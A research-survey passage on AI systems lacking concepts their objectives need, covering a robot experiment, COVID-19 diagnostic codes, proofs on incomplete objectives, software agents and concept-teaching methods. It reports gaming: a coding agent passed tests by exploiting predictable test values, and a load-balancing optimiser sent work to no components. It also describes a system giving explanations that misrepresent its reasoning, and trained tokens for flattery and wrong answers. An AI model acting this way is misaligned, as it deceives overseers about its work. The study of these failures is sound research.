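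All three conditions eventually held on another problem, in which the condiments start outside the camera's view. Once the evaluator reported this correctly, the proposer requested a model that chooses where to look. The proposer found a bug in that model, requested a repair and built a search skill. By round 16, the robot was looking around for objects it could not see.

It is less clear how much of the failure came from the missing concept. The robot completes the task only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the other fourteen steps each succeeded 80% of the time, the robot would complete the task only 4% of the time even with a perfect shelf finder. In the later rounds, fewer than 1% of fridge attempts got through five steps.

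Bad record-keeping also contributed. The system mistook 88 proposals containing research requests for ordinary code changes, tested them and filed them as failures. The proposer read those records and declined the shelf problem 15 times because a request was supposedly on file. Its requests had mostly been for repairs to Florence-2 anyway, and a person had to suggest vision-language models. The third agent then installed several, but no skill ever called them, so the robot never attempted the task with the missing concept available.

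This was a single run in one simulated kitchen, with no control group. The GPT models changed during the run, and people made 113 repairs to the tests and evaluators. Wang accepts that the run can't establish how much each cause contributed, and proposes experiments that could refute the diagnosis. In one, researchers would freeze the robot's software, replace only the region finder and test the result in new kitchens. If the robot found regions no more often and got no further through the task, the missing relation was not what held it back. Another would compare, on an equal budget, a proposer that can only repair existing models with one that switches to a different kind of model when it detects signs of displacement. Nobody ran either experiment as part of the project.

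### Codes for "other" and fields with two meanings

People filling in forms cope with a missing concept more simply, by choosing "other". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, observes that options such as "none of the above" and "not applicable" turn up almost anywhere people have to choose between categories.

In early 2020, American doctors had to record COVID-19, which had no code in ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suggested using an existing code, B97.29, "other coronavirus as the cause of diseases classified elsewhere". On 1 April, a dedicated code, U07.1, replaced it.

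Yang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Use of and Comorbidities Associated With Diagnostic Codes for COVID-19*, examined what this did to insurance records. In 2018 and 2019, only one of the ten diagnoses that most often accompanied B97.29 was associated with COVID-19, compared with six of the ten in 2020. A researcher who counted the code across all three years would mix two groups of patients. Some clinics also kept using the old code after April, so anyone who searched only for the new one would miss 9,714 patients, or 3.4% of those with either code. Yang and colleagues recommend searching for both. They expect few false matches, because the pandemic explains the jump in the old code's use, but they can't tell from the code which coronavirus a particular patient had.

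The confusion would have lasted longer under the original schedule. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, and its classification committee established U07.1 at a meeting the next day. But the CDC, in *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020), did not plan to introduce it until October. The WHO could act quickly because it had already set codes aside. According to the NHS's *Chapter XXII*, the British health service's listing of these codes, the WHO reserves U00 to U49 for new diseases and lists the subcodes of U07 before they are assigned a meaning, so that every electronic system has them ready.

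Long COVID went through the same cycle. Doctors appear to have recorded it under B94.8, a general code for the after-effects of infections, until it got its own code, U09.9, in October 2021. *Insights from an N3C RECOVER EHR-based cohort study characterizing SARS-CoV-2 reinfections* therefore had to count patients with either code.

Engineers can also give an existing database field a second meaning. Suppose the route planner receives live data from the bridge keepers but has no concept of an opening. An engineer adds 10,000 metres to the recorded length of bridge b whenever it is about to open. The planner now avoids the bridge, without any change to its vocabulary or utility function. But this is safe only if the field is used solely for choosing routes, and the programs that estimate arrival times and report how far people cycle each month also read it.

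### Objectives that leave out something people value

Semantic displacement and residual codes are attempts to capture a missing concept. An objective can also entirely omit something people care about, and a program that optimises the objective will then sacrifice that thing whenever doing so scores better on the objective.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) expect such omissions to be routine. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, they compare an AI system's reward to a contract. Contracts leave things out mainly because covering every eventuality would be impossible or too expensive, and reward designers face similar limits.

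Suppose a delivery robot divides ten units of a resource between speed and quiet. People's true utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, but the robot's objective counts only speed.

| Speed | Quiet | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) doubles the robot's score and lowers true utility from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of that loss comes late, since the first unit taken from quiet lowers utility by 0.02 and the last lowers it by 0.84. If the robot starts at (1, 9) instead, its first four steps make people better off, so the objective would appear to work at first.

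Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general versions of this result. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and more of each is better. They assume the following:

- The true utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. The attributes therefore compete for limited resources.
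- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The robot's objective is continuous, depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those.
- The robot pushes its objective as far as it will go, and nobody changes the objective or switches the robot off.

The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is that if any quiet were left, the robot could trade some of it for more speed, so the state would not be final.

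This need not be a disaster. In the example, quiet stops falling at zero and utility stops falling at 3.16. The paper's second theorem covers unlimited losses and needs a further condition: for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the robot will eventually reduce people's utility to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

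Suppose utility is −(e^−speed + e^−quiet), speed and quiet still add up to at most ten, and quiet can become negative. Utility is about −0.01 when speed and quiet are both 5. It falls to −148 when quiet is −5 and speed is 15, and to about −22,000 when quiet is −10.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If utility is speed plus quiet, the robot can swap one for the other forever and utility stays at ten, so omitting quiet does no harm. The harm comes from trade-offs that get worse the further they go.

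Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the designers measure only the first two. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. As the system optimizes the measured pair, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, ending below its starting point whichever pair the designers measure. If no attribute can go below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing two of them with equal weight gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

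The assumptions limit what we can conclude about ordinary software. The route planner's objective omits waiting at bridges, but the planner can't make a bridge stay open longer, and a wait lasts only minutes. It would accept a longer wait only where a shorter route happens to have one. Omissions are more dangerous in a system that can keep reducing what its objective leaves out and gain from each reduction.

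### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. If its objective matches true utility when those attributes are held fixed, any increase in its score also increases true utility. From (1, 5), with four units unused, the robot could raise speed to 5 and improve utility from 3.24 to 4.47. From (1, 9), it could not raise speed without reducing quiet, so it could do nothing.

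It is hard for a robot to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and harder still when it lacks a concept for one of them. For example, to keep quiet unchanged, the robot must detect when quiet changes, and it may have no way of representing quiet.

In the second remedy, a person watches the robot and replaces its objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, since it might destroy a great deal of quiet for a tiny gain in speed before anyone reacts. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is then to switch the robot off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an attribute omitted from its objective only to gain on those included.

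The person then chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources that the increase uses. At (1, 9), speed has a sensitivity of 0.5 and quiet has a sensitivity of 0.17, so the person asks for speed. At (5, 5), the two are equal, and the person switches the robot off. Each step is sure to increase utility as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond.

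If the robot combines the two remedies, it can reach the best possible state. At each interval, it trades the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one and holds the rest fixed. This requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies, and U must also be concave and C convex.

In this model the person can put any attribute into the objective, though never all of them at once. An engineer can't do this when the system lacks a concept for one of the attributes. If the robot can represent speed but can never represent quiet, a person can still stop it at (5, 5). But if the world starts at (9, 1), nobody can ask the robot to restore the quiet.

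### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem through information. They consider a very capable agent whose objective scores outcomes, whatever actions led to them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve by acting with no information at all. To keep the agent above V, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

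(1/p) × D(V ‖ ε)

Here p is the agent's chance of bringing about a specific outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. ε is roughly the value people would get if the agent optimised an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are.

The bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, it is about four billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is a lot of preference data but still feasible to collect. Marklund and colleagues have much larger figures in mind for a coding agent, where an outcome is the whole record of the agent's future observations. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some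 were unattainable.

The main theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, learning that one cyclist dislikes waiting at a barrier would not help predict whether the next one does. Concepts are useful because they settle many cases at once, so the theorem describes a designer with no useful concepts.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, everything in a group has the same value, and p is the chance of reaching *some* outcome in a group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable under the same conditions. That seems doubtful for broad groups. The planner could almost never produce one exact second-by-second record of a ride, but on nearly every morning it can find a route with no closed barrier,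 so p is close to 1 and the multiplier has almost no effect.

They also prove that a weaker agent can be useful. Under a mild technical condition, any limit on the number of bits allows some objective that does better than acting without information, provided the agent optimises it gently enough. This is the same effect as stopping the delivery robot at (5, 5), but the proof doesn't show where to stop.

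### Is the fault in fixing the specification?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that trouble begins when a specification is closed, meaning it stops updating from the process it governs. The argument combines three philosophical problems. Data about what people choose does not establish what they ought to choose. According to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, some values have no common measure, so no utility function can rank every outcome. An AI system also changes the world in which people defined its values, so the definitions go out of date.

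Suppose designers train a system to be "transparent", meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it learns to produce clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The designers now need to separate these from clear explanations that do, but "transparent" covers both, and more training data labelled with that word won't separate them.

Spizzirri lists four things that can be closed: the system's parameters, its objective, human oversight and its concepts. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing.

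Spizzirri agrees that having people keep updating the specification is the right direction but objects that this "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system still optimises a fixed target between updates.

That objection would also rule out methods that work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy is a series of fixed objectives, and in their model it makes people better off at every step if the robot moves slowly enough. The WHO's disease classification is also fixed between revisions, yet a committee added a concept to it a day after the emergency began. Both methods depend on revisions that come quickly enough and can introduce what is missing.

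Spizzirri argues more convincingly that new data in old concepts is not enough. In the records that Yang and colleagues studied, 26,414 patients received the code B97.29 in the first nine months of 2020. Thousands more entries under the same code would not have shown which coronavirus each patient had.

Spizzirri thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside monitoring, but worries about autonomous systems that change the world faster than anyone revises their instructions. Spizzirri proposes instead a system that forms and revises its own values, including the concepts in them, through continuing interaction with people. Spizzirri acknowledges the risks that these values might drift, that someone might manipulate them, and that the rules for monitoring them could themselves become closed. Whether anyone can build such a system is an open question, and the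 argument does not rule out a closed approach that nobody has thought of yet.

### Software agents and unstated requirements

Programmers who use AI agents already deal with omitted requirements. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. It had noticed that the test values were predictable, so it regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. In another case, an optimiser improved a load-balancing score by sending no work to some components.

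They distinguish the *requirement gap*, between what people want and what they wrote down, from the *model gap*, between the real world and the conditions assumed in testing. The database had both gaps, because nobody had written down that it must keep whatever values clients supply, and because real values are unpredictable.

This differs from the case of the top shelf. "Store", "client" and "value" already had clear meanings, so the team could repair the requirement by adding one missing sentence, whereas the robot was missing a concept. An optimiser can exploit either gap, because in both cases doing the wrong thing leaves its objective unchanged.

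Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in a changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour without being able to state the rule it breaks, and they discover some of their requirements only by watching the system work. Agents increase the danger because they try many more solutions than a human programmer could, and they can learn more from each test result about what will pass.

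They allow exceptions. If an 8-bit adder only has to produce the correct sum modulo 256, a designer can state that requirement completely and cover every possible input. Timing and power consumption would need separate requirements.

The best reply is that capable agents will supply the common sense that requirements leave out. Any experienced programmer knows that a database has to store data, and a good model can apply that knowledge too, so a second agent could review the first one's work. Krentsel and colleagues answer that reviewers who rely on the same requirements and tests can miss the same problems. They want people to revise the requirements, tests and assumptions using evidence from real use, and to release each new version gradually.

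They predict that stronger agents will resolve the common, well-documented omissions and leave the rare or local ones. Their cases show that agents exploit omissions but not how often, and they call for research on how often such gaps occur and how much harm they do as agents improve. In one of their examples, a storage agent has learned how to delete a file but not whether the file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. More examples of ordinary deletions would not settle that, so someone with authority over the system has to decide.

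## Teaching an agent a concept it lacks

A robot arm can detect that its features don't explain a person's push without identifying what the person wanted. Someone then has to teach it the missing concept. Researchers have tried teaching concepts through spoken corrections, movements of the arm, yes-or-no questions about images and, for language models, examples of text.

### Colour words from corrections

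Warehouse packers follow long manuals whose rules change when the company starts selling something new. If it starts selling batteries, a new rule may require the label to be on the left of the package, but a packing program may have no concept of "left". Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, studied a simpler version of this problem with ten coloured blocks on a simulated table.

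The agent has to stack all ten blocks in one tower. It knows there may be rules about which colours go on which, but it doesn't know the rules, and it has no colour words or categories. It receives each block's colour as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light.

When the agent makes a mistake, a teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks". This could mean either of two rules:

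- *The red rule*: every red block must sit on a blue block.
- *The blue rule*: every blue block must have a red block on top of it.

The teacher also points at the tower if it already breaks the rule. If the tower is fine so far but a block on the table can no longer go anywhere, the teacher points at that block.

Suppose the agent puts one block on another and the teacher points at the tower. Either the teacher meant the red rule, and the top block is red and the lower one is not blue, or the teacher meant the blue rule, and the lower block is blue and the top one is not red. The agent could work out the rule from the colours or the colours from the rule, but it is sure of neither, so it estimates both together. Suppose it already gives a probability of 0.9 that the top block is red and 0.2 that the lower block is blue. The red rule then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the blue rule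 gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the red rule has a probability of 0.72/0.74, or about 97%. The probability that the top block is red also rises to 97%, and the agent stores the block's three numbers as an example of "red", weighted by that probability.

The agent grounds the word in these weighted examples. It judges a new block by how close the block's colour is to the stored ones, then gives the rules and its best guesses about the colours to an ordinary planning program. If the program can't find a legal tower, the agent assumes it has misjudged a colour, because every problem has a solution. It then looks for the most probable set of colours that allows a legal tower.

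Appelgren and Lascarides tested the agent on four sets of rules, with 50 starting arrangements for each. They compared it with an agent that learned only from the teacher's "no" and pointing, and ignored everything else the teacher said. The first agent made fewer mistakes on all four sets, and on most of them it eventually made almost none. The second agent reached that level only on the set with a single rule. Even there, it had 25 rules about categories with names like C15, while the first agent had learned the one correct rule. This is a small case of semantic displacement, since the second agent used the 25 rules to imitate "red" and "blue" without having either concept.

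Words helped most when the rules shared them. When all three rules in a set mentioned red, the agent that used words learned much faster than the one that didn't. When the three rules had no colour in common, it learned only slightly faster.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake, and the agent knew exactly how it decided when to correct and where to point. The agent also knew the two forms a rule could take. It could fill these with new words but could not have learned a different kind of rule, such as a limit on the tower's height. Appelgren and Lascarides call the work a proof of concept. They expect that learning to recognise things in realistic images could take thousands of examples, and a human teacher would lose patience long before that.

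### Traces along which a feature fades

A correction shows that something is wrong with a robot's path, but it gives little information about the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) therefore asks people for data about the feature itself. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. If the robot has low confidence that its existing features explain the push, it asks for this data in the form of *feature traces*.

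To give a trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. If the feature is closeness to the laptop, they start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights. The robot uses the traces to train φ, a small neural network that gives each state s a number φ(s) between 0 and 1.

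Along a trace, each state should have a higher value than the states after it. People don't move the arm perfectly, so the method treats this ordering as probable rather than certain. The probability that s has more of the feature than s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

The ordering within each trace doesn't make different traces comparable. The method therefore also assumes that all traces start at about the same value, near 1, and end at about the same value, near 0. The training loss is

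L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s ≻ s′) · P(s′ ≻ s)].

The left sum runs over all pairs of states from the same trace, with s earlier than s′, and shrinks as the network learns to order them correctly. The right sum runs over pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces, and is smallest when the two states in each pair have equal values. A few traces provide a lot of training data. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs.

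The robot then adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero and goes back to the push that it could not explain. It updates the weight with

θ_new = θ_old − α(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(original path)),

where Φ is the sum of the feature's values along a path, α sets the size of the step, and a higher θ makes the feature more costly. If the push lowers the sum from 12 to 4 and α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.8, and the robot plans a new path further from the laptop. The traces teach the robot what closeness to the laptop is, and the push teaches it how much closeness matters.

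The usual alternative is to learn a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. The researchers compared the two methods on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states. One likely reason is that a person demonstrating how to carry a cup rarely moves it over the laptop, so the robot sees few examples of what to avoid.

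Twelve less experienced people taught three features, with ten traces for each. They used a simulator because of the pandemic. Their features had much smaller errors than an untrained network. The errors did not differ significantly from those of the experts' features (p = 0.096), though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on these features still beat the demonstration method, but experts had supplied the corrections used to set the weights.

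All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. At home, someone who pushes a robot away because it makes them uneasy would first have to work out what bothers them, then find a movement along which it steadily decreases. Bobu and colleagues give "comfort" as an example of a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way.

The robot also needed help with its inputs, which were 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained each feature on either positions or orientations, which means that a person had chosen the relevant kind of input before the robot learned the feature.

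A follow-up paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also uses traces before anyone has corrected the robot. People teach the robot each feature separately, then teach it how to combine them.

### Finding examples through cause and effect

Traces suit features that vary by degree, but many concepts either apply or don't. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that teaches such concepts to agents that take images as input. PRESCA keeps a list of named concepts, each with a classifier, a program that determines whether the concept applies to an image. When a user names a concept that isn't on the list, PRESCA learns a classifier for it and adds the concept to the list, so later users can use it too.

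In one example, an agent in a simple two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft has to take a ladder to a target. It can make a ladder from planks, or go into a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept of a storage area.

PRESCA could show the user random images and ask whether the agent is in the storage area. If that were true in one image out of 50, it would take about 5,000 questions to find 100 positive examples. To save questions, PRESCA uses a causal link between the new concept and a known one. Here the system already has the concept "has broken ladder", and the user tells it that the agent must be in the storage area to get one. The process then has five steps:

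1. The agent acts at random until "has broken ladder" changes from false to true. Just before that change, it must have been in the storage area. PRESCA collects 40 of these states.
2. The agent takes short random walks from them, and the user labels the states along the way until there are 100 positive examples. This step assumes *locality*: if a concept is true in one state, it is probably true in states a few actions away.
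3. The user labels randomly chosen states until there are 200 negative examples. This step assumes *rarity*: the concept is true in only a small proportion of states.
4. PRESCA trains the classifier on these labels.
5. It retrains the agent with a penalty of 2 for every state in which the classifier detects the storage area.

The user had to answer only 303 questions, three more than the 300 labels PRESCA needed. On all ten test maps, the retrained agent delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area. An agent trained on the original reward entered it every time, because the researchers had given it a bonus of 2 for picking up the broken ladder. The penalty outweighs that bonus because the agent incurs it on entering and again after picking up the broken ladder, while still inside.

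The link can also be indirect. A system that has only the concept "has ladder" must first learn the intermediate concept "has broken ladder". It must also check its guesses with the user, because the ladder might have come from planks. A rough classifier is often good enough for the intermediate concept. The user draws boxes around the relevant part of 15 images, and the program labels similar images automatically. With the boxes, this took 381 questions instead of 527, and 382 instead of 689 when there were two intermediate concepts.

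Soni and colleagues tested PRESCA in one game, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Some concepts would break its assumptions. In this game, for example, "the agent is facing north" can become false after a single turn, and an agent that turned at random would face north about a quarter of the time. The user also has to know how the new concept is causally linked to something already on the list. This would be easy for bridge openings, since an opening makes cyclists stop. If the route planner already recorded long stops, it could ask riders only about those moments.

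### A new word for a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. In neologism learning, researchers add a new token and train only its embedding, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

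They took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to each. The name "~short" is only for human readers. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's and gets its new meaning from training. For each question, a stronger model wrote an answer y⁺ with the desired quality, and y⁻ was an ordinary answer without it. If r(y) is the increase in the log-probability of answer y since training began, the loss is

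L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The left term favours y⁺ over y⁻, and the right term makes y⁺ itself more probable.

Because the rest of the model had not changed, the researchers could ask it in English what the new word meant, although it had never seen a definition. They asked it for synonyms and then asked it 12 questions about the word. Another model condensed the 12 answers into an instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with the instruction, or with one of the synonyms, to see whether the replacement had the same effect.

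The percentages below show how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each one closed.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Instruction from Gemma's answers | Best synonym | Some of Gemma's synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% | detailed, extensive |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% | exact, precise |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | statement, declaration |
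| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% | solitary, lone |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% | unmatched, unrivaled |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% | ineffective, unproductive |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% | small, tiny |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. Gemma's explanations of the words were less reliable. It once described the responses for the wrong-answer word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is close. But it described the word for flattery as an "almost robotic" and overly formal way of speaking.

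The odd synonyms probably come from the words the embeddings were copied from. The embedding for "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary" and "lone" as synonyms. The one for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact" and "precise". In these cases Gemma seems to have described the old word, even though the new word had a different effect on its answers.

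An explanation can also do well in the replacement test without being right. The training examples of wrong answers came from a request for answers with factual errors or other serious flaws, but the instruction for wrong answers was to give random words or strings of characters. It scored 127% because a random string is certainly a wrong answer, and the test measures only how wrong the answers are.

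In an informal experiment with the single-sentence word, Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model that had never been given the trained word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it signals brevity to these models but not to people.

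In this method the model can read the new word but can't write it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) added the ability to write it, and also trained the word on questions such as whether a passage contains the quality or which of two passages contains more of it. This makes the word more useful as a concept, since people may want a model to recognise and report a quality as well as produce it.

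### Do language models already have these concepts?

Most of the behaviours in the table have ordinary English names, so a user who wants a one-sentence answer, for example, could ask for one. This suggests an objection to teaching concepts at all. A large language model is trained on so much human writing that it may already have nearly every human concept. It would lack only access, meaning a word that picks out the concept or a connection to the part of the system that acts.

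Experiments with common concepts support this. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to children, and compared each with the plain English instruction that had produced its training examples. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. The new words did not combine well, and using both lowered the score for answers suited to children to 23.4%.

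Stronger models can also learn a new word from a prompt. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each word in the prompt, without any training, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. In *KoNeoBench* (2026), which tests models on recently coined Korean words, GPT-5.4's definitions scored 7.49 out of 10 without usage examples and 8.69 with them. Wang's household robot also fits the objection, since a small vision-language model could find the top shelf at once but the robot's skills never called it.

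If a model already has the concepts, designers may not need a fixed vocabulary for goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that keeps the user's goals as a changing list of English phrases. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to a vanilla cake for 12 people and then adds "no dairy". The assistant can add this to the list without anyone first defining a dairy feature.

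But an assistant that can express any goal may still fail to generate the right one. Ma and colleagues tested this part of their system on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, their best ranking method chose it every time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%. A model that answered the questions directly, without the choices, scored only 37%, so part of the drop may come from models' inability to answer the questions. A test on real users' goals would be more informative.

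Models also lack some words. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) found that five models could define only 13–30% of Korean words from the year their training data ended, but they could infer a word's meaning from a single use.

A model that infers a concept from a prompt may still be unable to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long random walk across it, so that consecutive words were always neighbours. In the open models they studied, the internal representations of the words came to reflect the grid. The researchers then gave the models a few examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked them to apply it to another word. The open models mostly failed, with about 40% accuracy even on the smaller grid, but some exceeded 75% when the researchers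 wrote out every word's coordinates.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. With the coordinates written out, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. Newer models may have closed this gap, but the models tested lacked more than a name for something they could already use.

Some useful concepts may not be human ones. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words to communicate because they have different concepts. A later experiment by Hewitt and colleagues tested the concept of an answer to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. English has no word for this. Five examples in the prompt produced such answers 28% of the time, and a trained word produced them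 67% of the time.

The objection is therefore convincing for concepts that many people have written about, and weaker for new, local or machine-specific ones. It also doesn't cover facts about the current situation. For example, a language model can explain how a bascule bridge works without having any information about whether bridge b is opening.

### What each method needs in place

These methods all need an input that contains the relevant information, a teacher who can recognise the concept, and a system that can accept the addition.

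| Method | Input that carries the information | What the teacher has to do | What receives the new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Colour values of each block | Notice mistakes and state the broken rule | Rules of two known forms |
| Feature traces | Positions or orientations of the arm and objects | Move the arm so that the feature steadily fades | A weighted list of features |
| PRESCA | An image of the map | Label images and give a causal link to a known concept | A list of concepts and a reward that can penalise them |
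| Neologism learning | The user's request, read by an already trained model | Provide answers with and without the quality | A table of embeddings that researchers can extend |

The hardest part of teaching the route planner is giving it the right input. Labelling won't help if the planner receives only a street map. Once it has a camera or a data feed from the bridge, teaching becomes easy, because any cyclist can recognise a shut barrier. A vision-language model could probably do most of the labelling.

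The planner's utility function would also need a penalty for openings, like the one PRESCA adds for the storage area. Neologism learning instead requires access to the model's embeddings, so someone who uses a commercial model only through a chat window can define a word in the prompt but can't train one.

Teachers also have to agree on what they are teaching. The experiments avoided this problem by using simulated teachers or fixed instructions. Real cyclists might disagree about when an opening begins, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn a mixture of their definitions. To prevent this, before labelling starts, the engineers would have to tell the cyclists to judge by the barriers.

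## Proposing new concepts automatically and deciding which to keep

In the teaching experiments, a person decided which concept the agent needed. Programs can also propose concepts themselves, by looking for patterns in their own solutions or by working through a list of new requirements. A program that names every pattern it finds will soon have thousands of names, and each one gives later searches another option to try at every step. A program therefore needs a way to decide which names to keep.

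### Repaying the cost of a concept

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, set two conditions for a worthwhile new primitive, a concept that solutions can use as a basic unit. L_old(f) is the length in bits of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within its search budget. L_new(f) is the same length after the system adds concept π, and L(π) is the length of π's description. Either solution length counts as infinite if the system finds no solution within the budget.

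1. *Amortized compression*: L(π) + Σ L_new(f) < Σ L_old(f), where the sums run over a family of tasks. The concept saves more than it costs.
2. *Feasibility extension*: some tasks in the family had no solution within the budget before, and have one now.

Suppose a concept takes 20 bits to describe and shortens each solution from 30 bits to 25. Over ten tasks, adding the concept reduces the total from 300 bits to 20 + 250 = 270. Over three tasks, it increases the total from 90 bits to 20 + 75 = 95. At four tasks the total is the same with or without the concept, so the first condition rules out concepts that help with only a few cases.

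Shorter solutions are also easier to find. A program that tries every string of bits, starting with the shortest, has to try up to two billion strings to find a 30-bit solution but at most 67 million to find a 25-bit one. If it can try only 100 million strings, the concept makes all ten tasks solvable and satisfies the second condition.

But whenever the second condition holds, the first condition tests only whether every task in the family now has a solution. The old total is infinite, and any finite total is smaller, so a concept that took a million bits to describe would pass as well. If one of the ten tasks still had no solution, both totals would be infinite and the concept would fail, even though it had made the other nine solvable.

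One repair is to add a fixed number of bits to the total for each unsolved task. At 100 bits each, the ten tasks account for 1,000 bits before and 270 after, and the million-bit concept fails again. Somebody has to choose that number, though, and in doing so decides how much solving a task is worth.

An infinite length can also have two causes. The list of steep bridges may be too long for the budget, in which case a larger budget would help. Or the route planner may have to predict bridge openings, which it can't do from a street map with any budget.

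### The verifier gap

Both conditions need a known family of tasks and a way to check the solutions. As a result, the present evaluator may be unable to judge a concept whose value becomes clear only after people have adopted it. Cao and Yang call this difficulty the verifier gap. It is worse than a slow test such as a drug trial, which may take years but has criteria for success that everyone knows beforehand. Physicists could not state many of the questions that made entropy valuable until they had the concept.

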